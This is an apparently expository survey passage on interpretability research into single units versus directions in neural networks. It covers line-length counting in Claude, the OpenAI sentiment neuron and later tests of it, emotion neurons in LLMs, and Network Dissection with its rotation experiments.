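The effect of ablation also depended on the sentences tested. On ordinary sentences from a standard test set, ablating the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit reduced it by less than ten percentage points. Without the artificial sentences, the singular unit would have looked fairly unimportant.

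### Counting characters in a Claude model

Nobody ran the same kind of test on the 2015 line-length cell, but researchers at Anthropic studied the same task ten years later. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Claude is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer computes a separate list of activations for each position in the text, rather than updating a stored value from one character to the next, and its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. It also reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, so its input doesn't directly show how many characters are in a line.

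In the paper's main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. To do this for any text, the model needs the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variation. A weighted sum of the activations, fitted to predict the count, explained 98.5% of the count's variance. But a weighted sum can predict the count fairly well from such a curve, so this result doesn't show that the model has a single counter.

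The team found the curve using a dictionary of ten million features, which are directions that a separate training procedure extracts from the model's activations. Ten of these features track the number of characters in the line. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters, the next at about 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges at higher counts. At 50 characters both are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either alone. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

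They tested the curve by removing the six dimensions that contain it and, for comparison, removing random dimensions. Removing the curve's dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a second experiment, they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, and the model's decision about whether to break the line changed accordingly. Replacing the activations in only those six dimensions was enough to change the decision.

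Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses six dimensions to store a single count because this makes the count more precise. If the counts from 1 to 150 had to fit on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring counts would be less than 0.007 apart and easy to confuse, while a much longer scale would require very large activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without large activations. The curve also makes the count easier to compare with the line width, which has its own curve. Some attention heads in effect rotate one of these curves until it lines up with the other at a small offset, so that they respond when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, since one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

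The count also comes from many components. Five attention heads in the first layer produce a rough estimate, and heads in the second layer refine it. The team found a way to mislead these heads by looking at what else they do. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where counting may have to restart. When the team inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

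The two studies don't establish that LSTMs count with one cell and transformers with many features. Karpathy and colleagues never checked whether other cells in their network also carried the line length. Their task may also have been easier, because lines in *War and Peace* have roughly the same length, while Claude had to handle widths from 15 to 150 characters. However, a fixed width doesn't seem to be enough to produce a single counter. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on text with one line width, and it still developed a smooth curve for the count. Ablating the dimensions that hold the curve had no effect early in training but did more and more harm as the curve took shape.

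Other models also keep a spread-out count. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports curves similar to Claude's in several open-weight models. In the three models where the team examined individual features, the 20 that varied most with position peaked at points across almost the whole line. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of the line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7%, a gap T-Tech attributes mainly to differences in the training data.

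### Quotes and brackets in transformers

Models seem to represent bracket depth, the number of brackets currently open, much like the character count. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that bracket depth lies on a curve covered by overlapping features in all the models tested. It found no such curve for the size of numbers, even though a weighted sum could predict size well.

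Tracking quotation marks may require a much simpler mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. A Python string can start with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. In one of these models, one unit in an early layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is due to end, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. Because the head can look back to the opening mark, no unit has to stay on throughout the string as the LSTM's quotation cell did.

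Gao and colleagues used ablation to test the small groups of components they found for such tasks. The model could still do a task when they fixed everything outside the group at its average activation, and did much worse when they ablated only the group. But they had trained the models specifically to be easy to interpret, so ordinary transformers may close strings using mechanisms that are harder to isolate.

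A model of the same kind has to decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One component responds to opening brackets, and an attention head averages this response over all the preceding tokens. Suppose the response is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 with one open bracket and 0.2 with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model mistakes the nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability, not trained to be sparse, made the same mistake.

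## The sentiment neuron and the tests that followed

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI described a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, which is harder to define than whether a quotation is open. Their network had learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Later tests contradicted that conclusion but did not settle whether the network relied on the unit.

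### One unit out of 4,096

The training text was 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes (in English, a byte is nearly always one character). The team chose reviews because earlier networks had learned from novels, and it suspected that this was why they did poorly on opinions about consumer goods. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character changes how the layer's previous outputs affect the gates. It had one layer of 4,096 units, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

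To classify a review, the team ran it through the network and recorded the value of all 4,096 cells after the last character, squeezed to between −1 and 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which answers "positive" when a weighted sum of these values, w·x + b, is above zero. The network's own weights stayed fixed. The fit makes this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

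Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, so the first term is small when the weighted sum has the correct sign and is far from zero. The second term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each weight, and λ sets its strength. The more common L2 penalty uses the square of each weight.

Suppose unit A ends at 1 after every positive review and at −1 after every negative one, and unit B is a faint copy that ends at 0.25 or −0.25. Many pairs of weights give a score of 1 on positive reviews:

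| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.94 | 0.24 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when A gets all the weight, while the L2 penalty is lowest when B keeps some. An L1 penalty therefore makes the unit with the strongest signal stand out. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the L1 classifier used surprisingly few units, looked closer, and found one that was highly predictive by itself. But a unit with zero weight can still carry information. In the example, B alone would classify every review correctly.

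A simple threshold on the sentiment neuron's final value classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so adding the other 4,095 eliminated only about one error in thirteen. The single unit also beat a strong earlier system that had learned from labelled reviews (91.87%), though not the best system of the time (94.09%). The neuron's final values fell into two clearly separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

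A signal this concentrated would explain why the classifier needed so few labels. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it matched a convolutional network trained on 6,920 labelled sentences after training on only 11. With all the labels, it reached 91.8% accuracy, above the previous best of 90.2%.

The team also used the network to write reviews, one character at a time, while holding the neuron at 1 or −1. With the neuron at 1, one sample begins "Best hammock ever!" With it at −1, another includes "A waste of time and money." The effect is imperfect, since one sample written at −1 opens with "Great little item." The paper prints a handful of samples and does not report how many had the intended sentiment.

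Radford and colleagues also reported weaker results. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and a ten-thousandfold increase in labels added little more than one percentage point. The final accuracy of 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of common words and phrases. They suggested that this was because Yelp reviewers write about hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention, and because the network's final state mostly reflected the last few sentences of a long review. The network was also poor at judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, but that test used captions like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which are very unlike Amazon reviews.

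"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why sentiment ended up in one unit, but suggests two possible reasons. Sentiment may be very useful for predicting the rest of a review. Also, an LSTM's gates multiply each cell's value separately, which may encourage the network to keep a property in a single cell rather than spread it over several.

### Classifying reviews without the neuron

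Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much the classifier needed the neuron. Morcos and colleagues had recently questioned whether interpretable units matter to a network's performance. Donnelly and Roegiest took the network that OpenAI had released and trained new classifiers on all of its units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone:

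| Accuracy (%) | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. On the Stanford sentences, deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000. Donnelly and Roegiest say the neuron hindered the classifier there, but the gain is too small to support that.

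They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units each, using the Stanford sentences. Most of the sets beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the results. The neuron itself can explain very few of these results, because a random set of 100 includes it only 2.4% of the time. Other units in the layer clearly hold plenty of information about sentiment too. Still, it took about 100 units to match one, so Radford and colleagues were right that the neuron's signal was unusually strong. But they were wrong to infer from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the other units held almost no information about sentiment. The gap shows only that those units add little to what the neuron already provides.

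A sentiment neuron also appeared when Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, as it had in an earlier reproduction by NVIDIA. In both copies, the neuron's value was negative for positive reviews. This is no surprise, because reversing the sign of a cell's value, and of all the weights that use it, leaves an LSTM's predictions unchanged.

Donnelly and Roegiest then added one word to the end of each test review. With "Wonderful" added, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% on the Stanford sentences, close to guessing. With "Terrible", accuracy on the Amazon product reviews fell from 91.38% to 48.01%. One word barely affected the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but ten positive words reduced accuracy there to 50.30%. Averaging each unit's value over the whole review, instead of taking its last value, almost eliminated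 the effect of the added words, but it lowered accuracy on the unaltered Stanford sentences to 88.03%.

The added words expose a weakness in using the final state to summarise a review. These classifiers used every unit, so the weakness isn't specific to the sentiment neuron. It may not be a fault in the language model either, because predicting the next character requires tracking the opinion the reviewer is expressing at that point. The OpenAI post shows the neuron's value shifting sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous".

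### Reading a unit and using it

A classifier trained on a network's activations shows what information a researcher can read from them, which is called decoding. The network may or may not use that information. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the network's predictions depend on unit A but not on unit B. A classifier without A still gets every review right by giving B a weight of 4, but fixing A at zero inside the network would remove all effect of sentiment on the text it writes. If the predictions depended on B and not on A, the classifiers' accuracies would be exactly the same, even though the network would work differently.

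Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, so the network ran intact. Some of the other units may have carried sentiment because the neuron had passed it to them through their gates. A stricter test would hold the neuron at zero while the network reads each review, then train a classifier on the remaining units. Measuring how much worse the network predicts reviews with the neuron held at zero would also show whether the language model depends on it. Neither paper reports this kind of experiment for the sentiment neuron, though Lakretz and colleagues did one with their number units.

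OpenAI's overwriting experiment changes the network while it runs, so it is evidence that the neuron influences the text. It doesn't show that sentiment reaches the output only through that neuron. If twenty other units also affected the tone, one unit held at an extreme value might still outweigh them. Holding the neuron at 1 for a whole review is also unnatural, because its value normally changes from phrase to phrase. A better test for other routes would be to hold the neuron at a neutral value, give the network the opening of an angry review, and see whether the continuation stays angry.

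### A sentiment direction in transformers

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the GPT-2 and Pythia transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. The team searched the residual stream for a direction that represented sentiment, using sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and negative versions of them. Their simplest method subtracted the average activation at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones.

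They tried five methods in all and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 to any of them. None of the directions was concentrated in a few coordinates. The team expected this, because nothing in a transformer's design favours single coordinates of the residual stream. LSTM cells are different in this respect, which fits Radford and colleagues' guess about the gates.

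To test whether the models used the direction, the team removed it while the model ran. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the list of activations, the new activations are

a′ = a − (a·v)v

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, 1). The amount of sentiment is a·v = 2.6, and removing it gives a′ = (1.44, −1.08), for which a′·v = 0. Setting only the first coordinate to zero would give (0, 1) and leave a sentiment of 0.8, so ablating single coordinates can fail to fully remove a property that lies along a direction.

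The test used film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing would give 50%, so the direction accounted for 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. This is evidence that the model itself used the direction, because no one retrained a classifier to work around the loss. The model still scored 12 points above chance, which suggests that it also had other information about sentiment.

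When the team removed the direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. The OpenAI post describes something similar in the LSTM, where the sentiment neuron's activation on "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film" dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence.

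In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues paired reviews of opposite sentiment and, in one layer of Pythia-1.4b, replaced one review's value along a sentiment direction with the other's. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases when the direction came from a method trained to change the model's answers, but in only 12% to 17% of cases with the other four directions. They acknowledge that the trained method may partly exploit quirks of the model, but a direction that separates positive from negative words well can evidently have only a modest effect on the output.

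*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar result in newer models. Removing a single direction for valence (how positive or negative a text is) lowered sentiment accuracy in all three language models tested, by as much as 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points.

The units in a transformer's feed-forward layers add to the residual stream whenever they are active. Tigges and colleagues found some in GPT-2 small that write strongly to the sentiment direction and seem to have specific triggers. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another to "but" after "not bad". These examples are informal, but they suggest that many narrow units contribute to one shared direction.

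### Emotion neurons in larger models

Some researchers have returned to looking for single units, this time for individual emotions, as in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (2025). Lee, Lee and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers of two of Meta's Llama models using about 294,000 machine-written dialogues, each expressing one of six emotions. For each unit, they calculated how often it was active for each emotion and scaled these rates into shares p that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 if the unit responds to only one emotion and highest if it responds equally to all six. They classed the 1% of units with the lowest entropy as emotion neurons. In the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, the number of these units per emotion ranged from 1,070 for surprise to 1,882 for anger.

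Fixing the disgust units at zero reduced that model's accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But zeroing the happiness units barely changed its accuracy on happiness, and zeroing the anger units slightly improved its accuracy on anger. In the larger model, with 70 billion weights, accuracy on disgust barely changed, while accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%. Lee and colleagues suggest that other units compensate when zeroing has little effect. They may be right, but zeroing would also have little effect if the method had picked units that the model doesn't use for that emotion.

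Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used the same 8-billion-weight model, much the same selection rule and a different set of dialogues. Fixing the selected units at zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, by 1 to 8 points. The team then developed a method that weakens units instead of silencing them, and accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points. But whenever accuracy doesn't fall, the method changes which units it weakens and weakens them more. They tuned it on separate data, which guards against fitting the test examples, but a method that searches for a drop will tend to find one. The result would be more convincing if the same tuning failed to produce a drop with randomly chosen units.

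The selection rule itself may be part of the trouble. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared several rules in models that recognise emotions in speech. Each time, they silenced 0.5% of the units and measured accuracy both on the emotion they had selected the units for and on the other emotions. The table gives the change in percentage points for two of their three models:

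| How they chose the units | Qwen2.5-Omni: same emotion | Other emotions | Audio Flamingo 3: same emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3 | – | −0.1 | – |
| Most often active | −7.6 | −7.3 | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.0 | 0.0 | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| Furthest from the unit's own average | −13.1 | 0.2 | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| Largest lead over the next emotion | −13.5 | 1.8 | −14.6 | 0.7 |

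Silencing the most active units damages everything, so a large drop alone is poor evidence of an emotion neuron. Entropy probably does badly because it doesn't account for how often a unit is active. A unit active on 0.1% of disgust tokens and never otherwise has an entropy of 0, the best possible score, but it can hardly matter much. A unit active on 60% of disgust tokens and 20% of the rest has an entropy near the maximum, although it separates disgust from other emotions far more often. The two rules at the bottom of the table compare the rates directly and would rank it higher.

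Even a good selection rule may find different units on different data. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found roughly 100 to 200 emotion units per layer with each dataset, but only about 10 per layer were common to the datasets, and the emotion a unit represented could change with the prompt. Directions were more stable, and a direction from one dataset could be used to classify emotions in another with little loss of accuracy. Units can also behave differently across languages. In a model that *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian, about 15% of the emotion-sensitive units behaved consistently across all four. That study only measured activations, and the model was not very good at recognising emotions in any of these languages.

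Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, combined the two approaches. They found a direction for each emotion in a 3-billion-weight Llama model, then ranked the units in each layer by their contribution to it, calculated as a unit's activation multiplied by how closely its outgoing weights align with the direction. Fixing the top two to four units per layer at zero caused most of the drop in the emotion's strength, and going up to 128 units added little. Random units had almost no effect. But the team measured strength along the same direction they had used to choose the units, so some drop was almost guaranteed. Their test on generated text is more informative. When they boosted the chosen units and attention heads, with no instruction to express an emotion, another language model classified 99.65% of the texts as having the intended emotion. As with the sentiment neuron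 held at 1, this shows that the chosen components influence the text, but not how many other ways the model can produce the emotion.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic worked with directions throughout, extracting 171 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each emotion word on a list. They measured decoding and influence separately. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to score 64 activities. Activation along the "blissful" direction rose with an activity's score (a correlation of 0.71), and activation along "hostile" fell with it (−0.74). They then added a direction to the model's activations while it read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303; the original scores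 ranged from about 580 to 2,470. Across the 35 directions tested this way, a direction's correlation with the scores closely predicted the effect of adding it (r = 0.85).

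## Scoring units against labelled concepts and random directions

Several of the studies of sentiment and emotion used directions rather than single units. In image networks, the debate over this choice goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They found that the images that most activate a random direction, meaning a random combination of units, looked as coherent as those that most activate a single unit. They suggested that meaning lies in a layer's whole activation space rather than in its individual units. If so, calling a unit a "dog snout" unit reveals little about it, because almost any direction in the layer could be given an equally good name.

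### Images that most activate a random direction

Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer produces for image x. Researchers who study unit i look for the test images with the highest activation:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here eᵢ gives a weight of 1 to unit i and 0 to every other unit, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list v of random weights:

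x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

The paper compares single units with random directions in AlexNet and in a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, using images the networks had not trained on. In the digit network, one unit seemed to prefer a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction seemed to prefer a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the paper describes single units as sensitive to white flowers or to round, spiky flowers, and random directions as sensitive to white dogs or to dogs with brown heads.

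The weakness of this comparison is that the researchers judged coherence by eye. The paper shows four units and four random directions for each network, but doesn't report how many directions looked coherent or include ratings from people who didn't know which rows of images came from single units. The top images for a direction may also look alike only because the layer gives similar photographs similar activations. In that case, if one white dog scores very high along any direction, other white dogs will score almost as high.

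### Object detectors in networks that recognise scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked paid crowd workers to judge the units instead. The researchers compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and the other trained on the Places dataset to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets.

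For each unit, workers looked at the relevant regions of the 60 images that activated it most. They named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The share that did fit is the unit's precision, so a unit with 48 lamps among its top 60 images has a precision of 80%. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

The scene network had more object units than the object network, even though it was trained without object labels. In its last convolutional stage, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type. To find out why the network detected these objects and not others, the team used a set of fully annotated photographs to measure which objects best distinguish one scene from another. The number of units for an object correlated strongly with how useful the object was for this (0.84) and less strongly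 with how common it was (0.54), which makes sense for a network trained to recognise scenes. But 115 of the 256 units in that stage did not detect objects, and the team couldn't rule out that textures or parts of objects also mattered.

Precision, like any measure based on top images, ignores a unit's weaker responses. People must also inspect every unit, which takes a lot of time in larger networks.

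### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a labelled collection of images and scored each unit against it. The collection, called Broden, merged several existing datasets and contained more than 60,000 images, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in an image a concept such as a lamp appears.

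1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the pixels that have the concept's label, L, by calculating the intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
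5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

The sums in step 4 run over all images with labels of the relevant type. Suppose there are only three photographs, of 100 pixels each:

| Photograph | Lamp pixels | Pixels in the unit's mask | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 18 | 8 | 60 |

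The IoU is 8/60, or about 0.13, so the method names the unit "lamp" unless another concept scores higher. The missed lamp in the second photograph and the false alarm in the third both lower the score, whereas precision on the top images would take no account of the missed lamp. (The example uses a looser threshold than the real method, to keep the numbers small.)

The team went back to crowd workers to check the names. It counted a unit in the scene-trained AlexNet as interpretable if workers agreed with a description people had written for it in the 2014 study. For these units, workers then judged whether the automatic name described most of the unit's top images, and a second group judged the human descriptions again. The breakdown by type comes from a longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017).

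| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| – for colours or textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| – for objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic name accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

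In the fifth layer, workers accepted the automatic name for 71% of the 194 interpretable units, or about 138 units, which is 54% of the whole layer. In the first layer, they accepted the name for only about 21 units, or 22% of the layer. The method does worst in the early layers, probably because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that units there respond to.

To compare networks, the team counted how many different concepts the units of the last convolutional layer matched, so ten "dog" units counted once. Deeper networks matched more concepts, with ResNet ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes gave more matches than training on objects. The longer paper lists a possible bias in this count, since a network with more units has more chances to match something. VGG matched the most concepts relative to its number of units. *Understanding the Role of Individual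 Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later used a slightly different version of the method and matched the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG to 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

The training task also mattered. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units but few object units. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour.

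### Rotating the layer

Because every unit had a score, Bau and colleagues could also repeat the comparison with random directions without relying on human visual judgment. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. Each of the 256 new "units" is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the new directions are still perpendicular to each other.

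With just two units, one for lamps and one for dogs, the effect of a 45° rotation is easy to work out:

| Photograph | Lamp unit | Dog unit | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Dog | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The first rotated unit has the same activation for both photographs, so neither name fits it. The second still responds most to dogs. A random rotation of 256 units mixes all of them, and few of the new units are likely to depend mainly on a single old one.

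After the full rotation, the units matched 80% fewer concepts. The team also applied the rotation gradually, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (full rotation), and the number of matches fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on a larger set of scenes and on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their matches, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

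The rotation doesn't have to change the network's accuracy. If r is the rotated list of activations and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) gives the original answers, because Qᵀ reverses the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations without being given Qᵀ. They took an AlexNet trained on scenes, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. How well a layer works therefore doesn't depend on how many of its units match labelled concepts.

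This contradicts the claim that single units are no easier to interpret than random directions. It also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues missed the difference. One rotated unit seemed to respond to heads, and the images that activated it most looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

But the result supports the other half of their argument, that the information belongs to the space as a whole, because the retrained layers could get nearly all of it from the rotated activations. Random directions are also a weak standard of comparison, since a unit can be better than a random direction and still be worse than the best direction for the same concept.

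### Why a layer's design can favour single units

One reason single units might be special is that a layer applies a simple function to each unit separately, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Suppose two units have totals of (2, −1). The function turns them into (2, 0). But if we first rotate the totals by 45°, we get about (2.12, 0.71). Both numbers are positive, so the function doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The result therefore depends on which directions the function acts along. The rotation experiment avoided this problem because it rotated activations that the layer had already computed, and the rest of the network could undo the rotation exactly.

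*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's units a privileged basis when something in the network's design makes their directions special, so that features are more likely to line up with single units. It gives word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in some language models, as a counterexample. Nothing in their design distinguishes the coordinate directions from any others, so there is no reason to inspect coordinates one at a time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) makes a similar argument about functions that act on each unit separately, but adds that activations may avoid the unit directions instead of clustering around them. The design can therefore lead training to treat these directions differently, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will be able to name what they represent.

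Some evidence that unit directions are special doesn't depend on human labels. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks that had the same architecture and training images but started from different random weights. Their activations matched significantly better unit by unit before a random rotation than after one, and the match got gradually worse as the rotation increased. If unit directions were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect separately trained networks to share them. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also concludes that the choice of directions matters, but that networks can reach the same accuracy with different sets of directions.

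Bau and colleagues found a related effect when they added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the units matched far fewer concepts. The researchers suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations, but they didn't test this explanation.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026) found that single coordinates in a transformer's residual stream are special, though only weakly. In the earlier work on sentiment directions, they were expected not to be, because no function acts on each coordinate of the residual stream separately. The 2026 paper reports almost no preference for single coordinates before training and a definite one afterwards, though this preference was much weaker than in vision networks, where the units lie much closer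 to the best possible set of directions. The paper also emphasizes that a privileged direction can represent more than one thing.

### How much overlap a name requires

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equally many pixels, they reach it when just under 8% of the mask falls on the concept, so a unit could be named "lamp" although 92% of the pixels where it is most active show something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, which matched the most concepts, only a small fraction of the units reach this threshold, and that only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit.

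Still, units rarely pass the cutoff by chance. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept also covers 0.5% and the two are unrelated, the expected IoU is about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cutoff. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts on the same images that produce the score makes a chance match more likely. But the rotated units had the same choice of concepts, so the drop after rotation shows that chance can't explain most of the names.

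A low IoU can also come from the activation threshold. Because a mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers 10% of them can't score much above 0.05 even if the whole mask lies inside it, and one that covers more than an eighth of them can hardly pass. But when Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, a unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both matched "brown" instead. Both descriptions of the horse unit may be right, since its strongest activations occur on horses and its weaker ones on brown things in general.

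The airplane unit in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues shows how much a unit's score depends on the measure. The unit, from a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and runways, had an IoU of only 9.0% for airplanes. But when the team used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane categories from the other 998, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. Because airplanes are rare, most of the images it picks out could still be of other things. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, then among 100,000 images, 100 from each category, it would pick out 171 of the 200 airplanes and about 14,400 other images.

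Network Dissection also names each unit after only its highest-scoring concept, even if several concepts pass the cutoff. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. A single name hides the fact that such units may respond to quite unrelated things. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and other studies have tested this by deleting units.

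### Measures that disagree about the same unit

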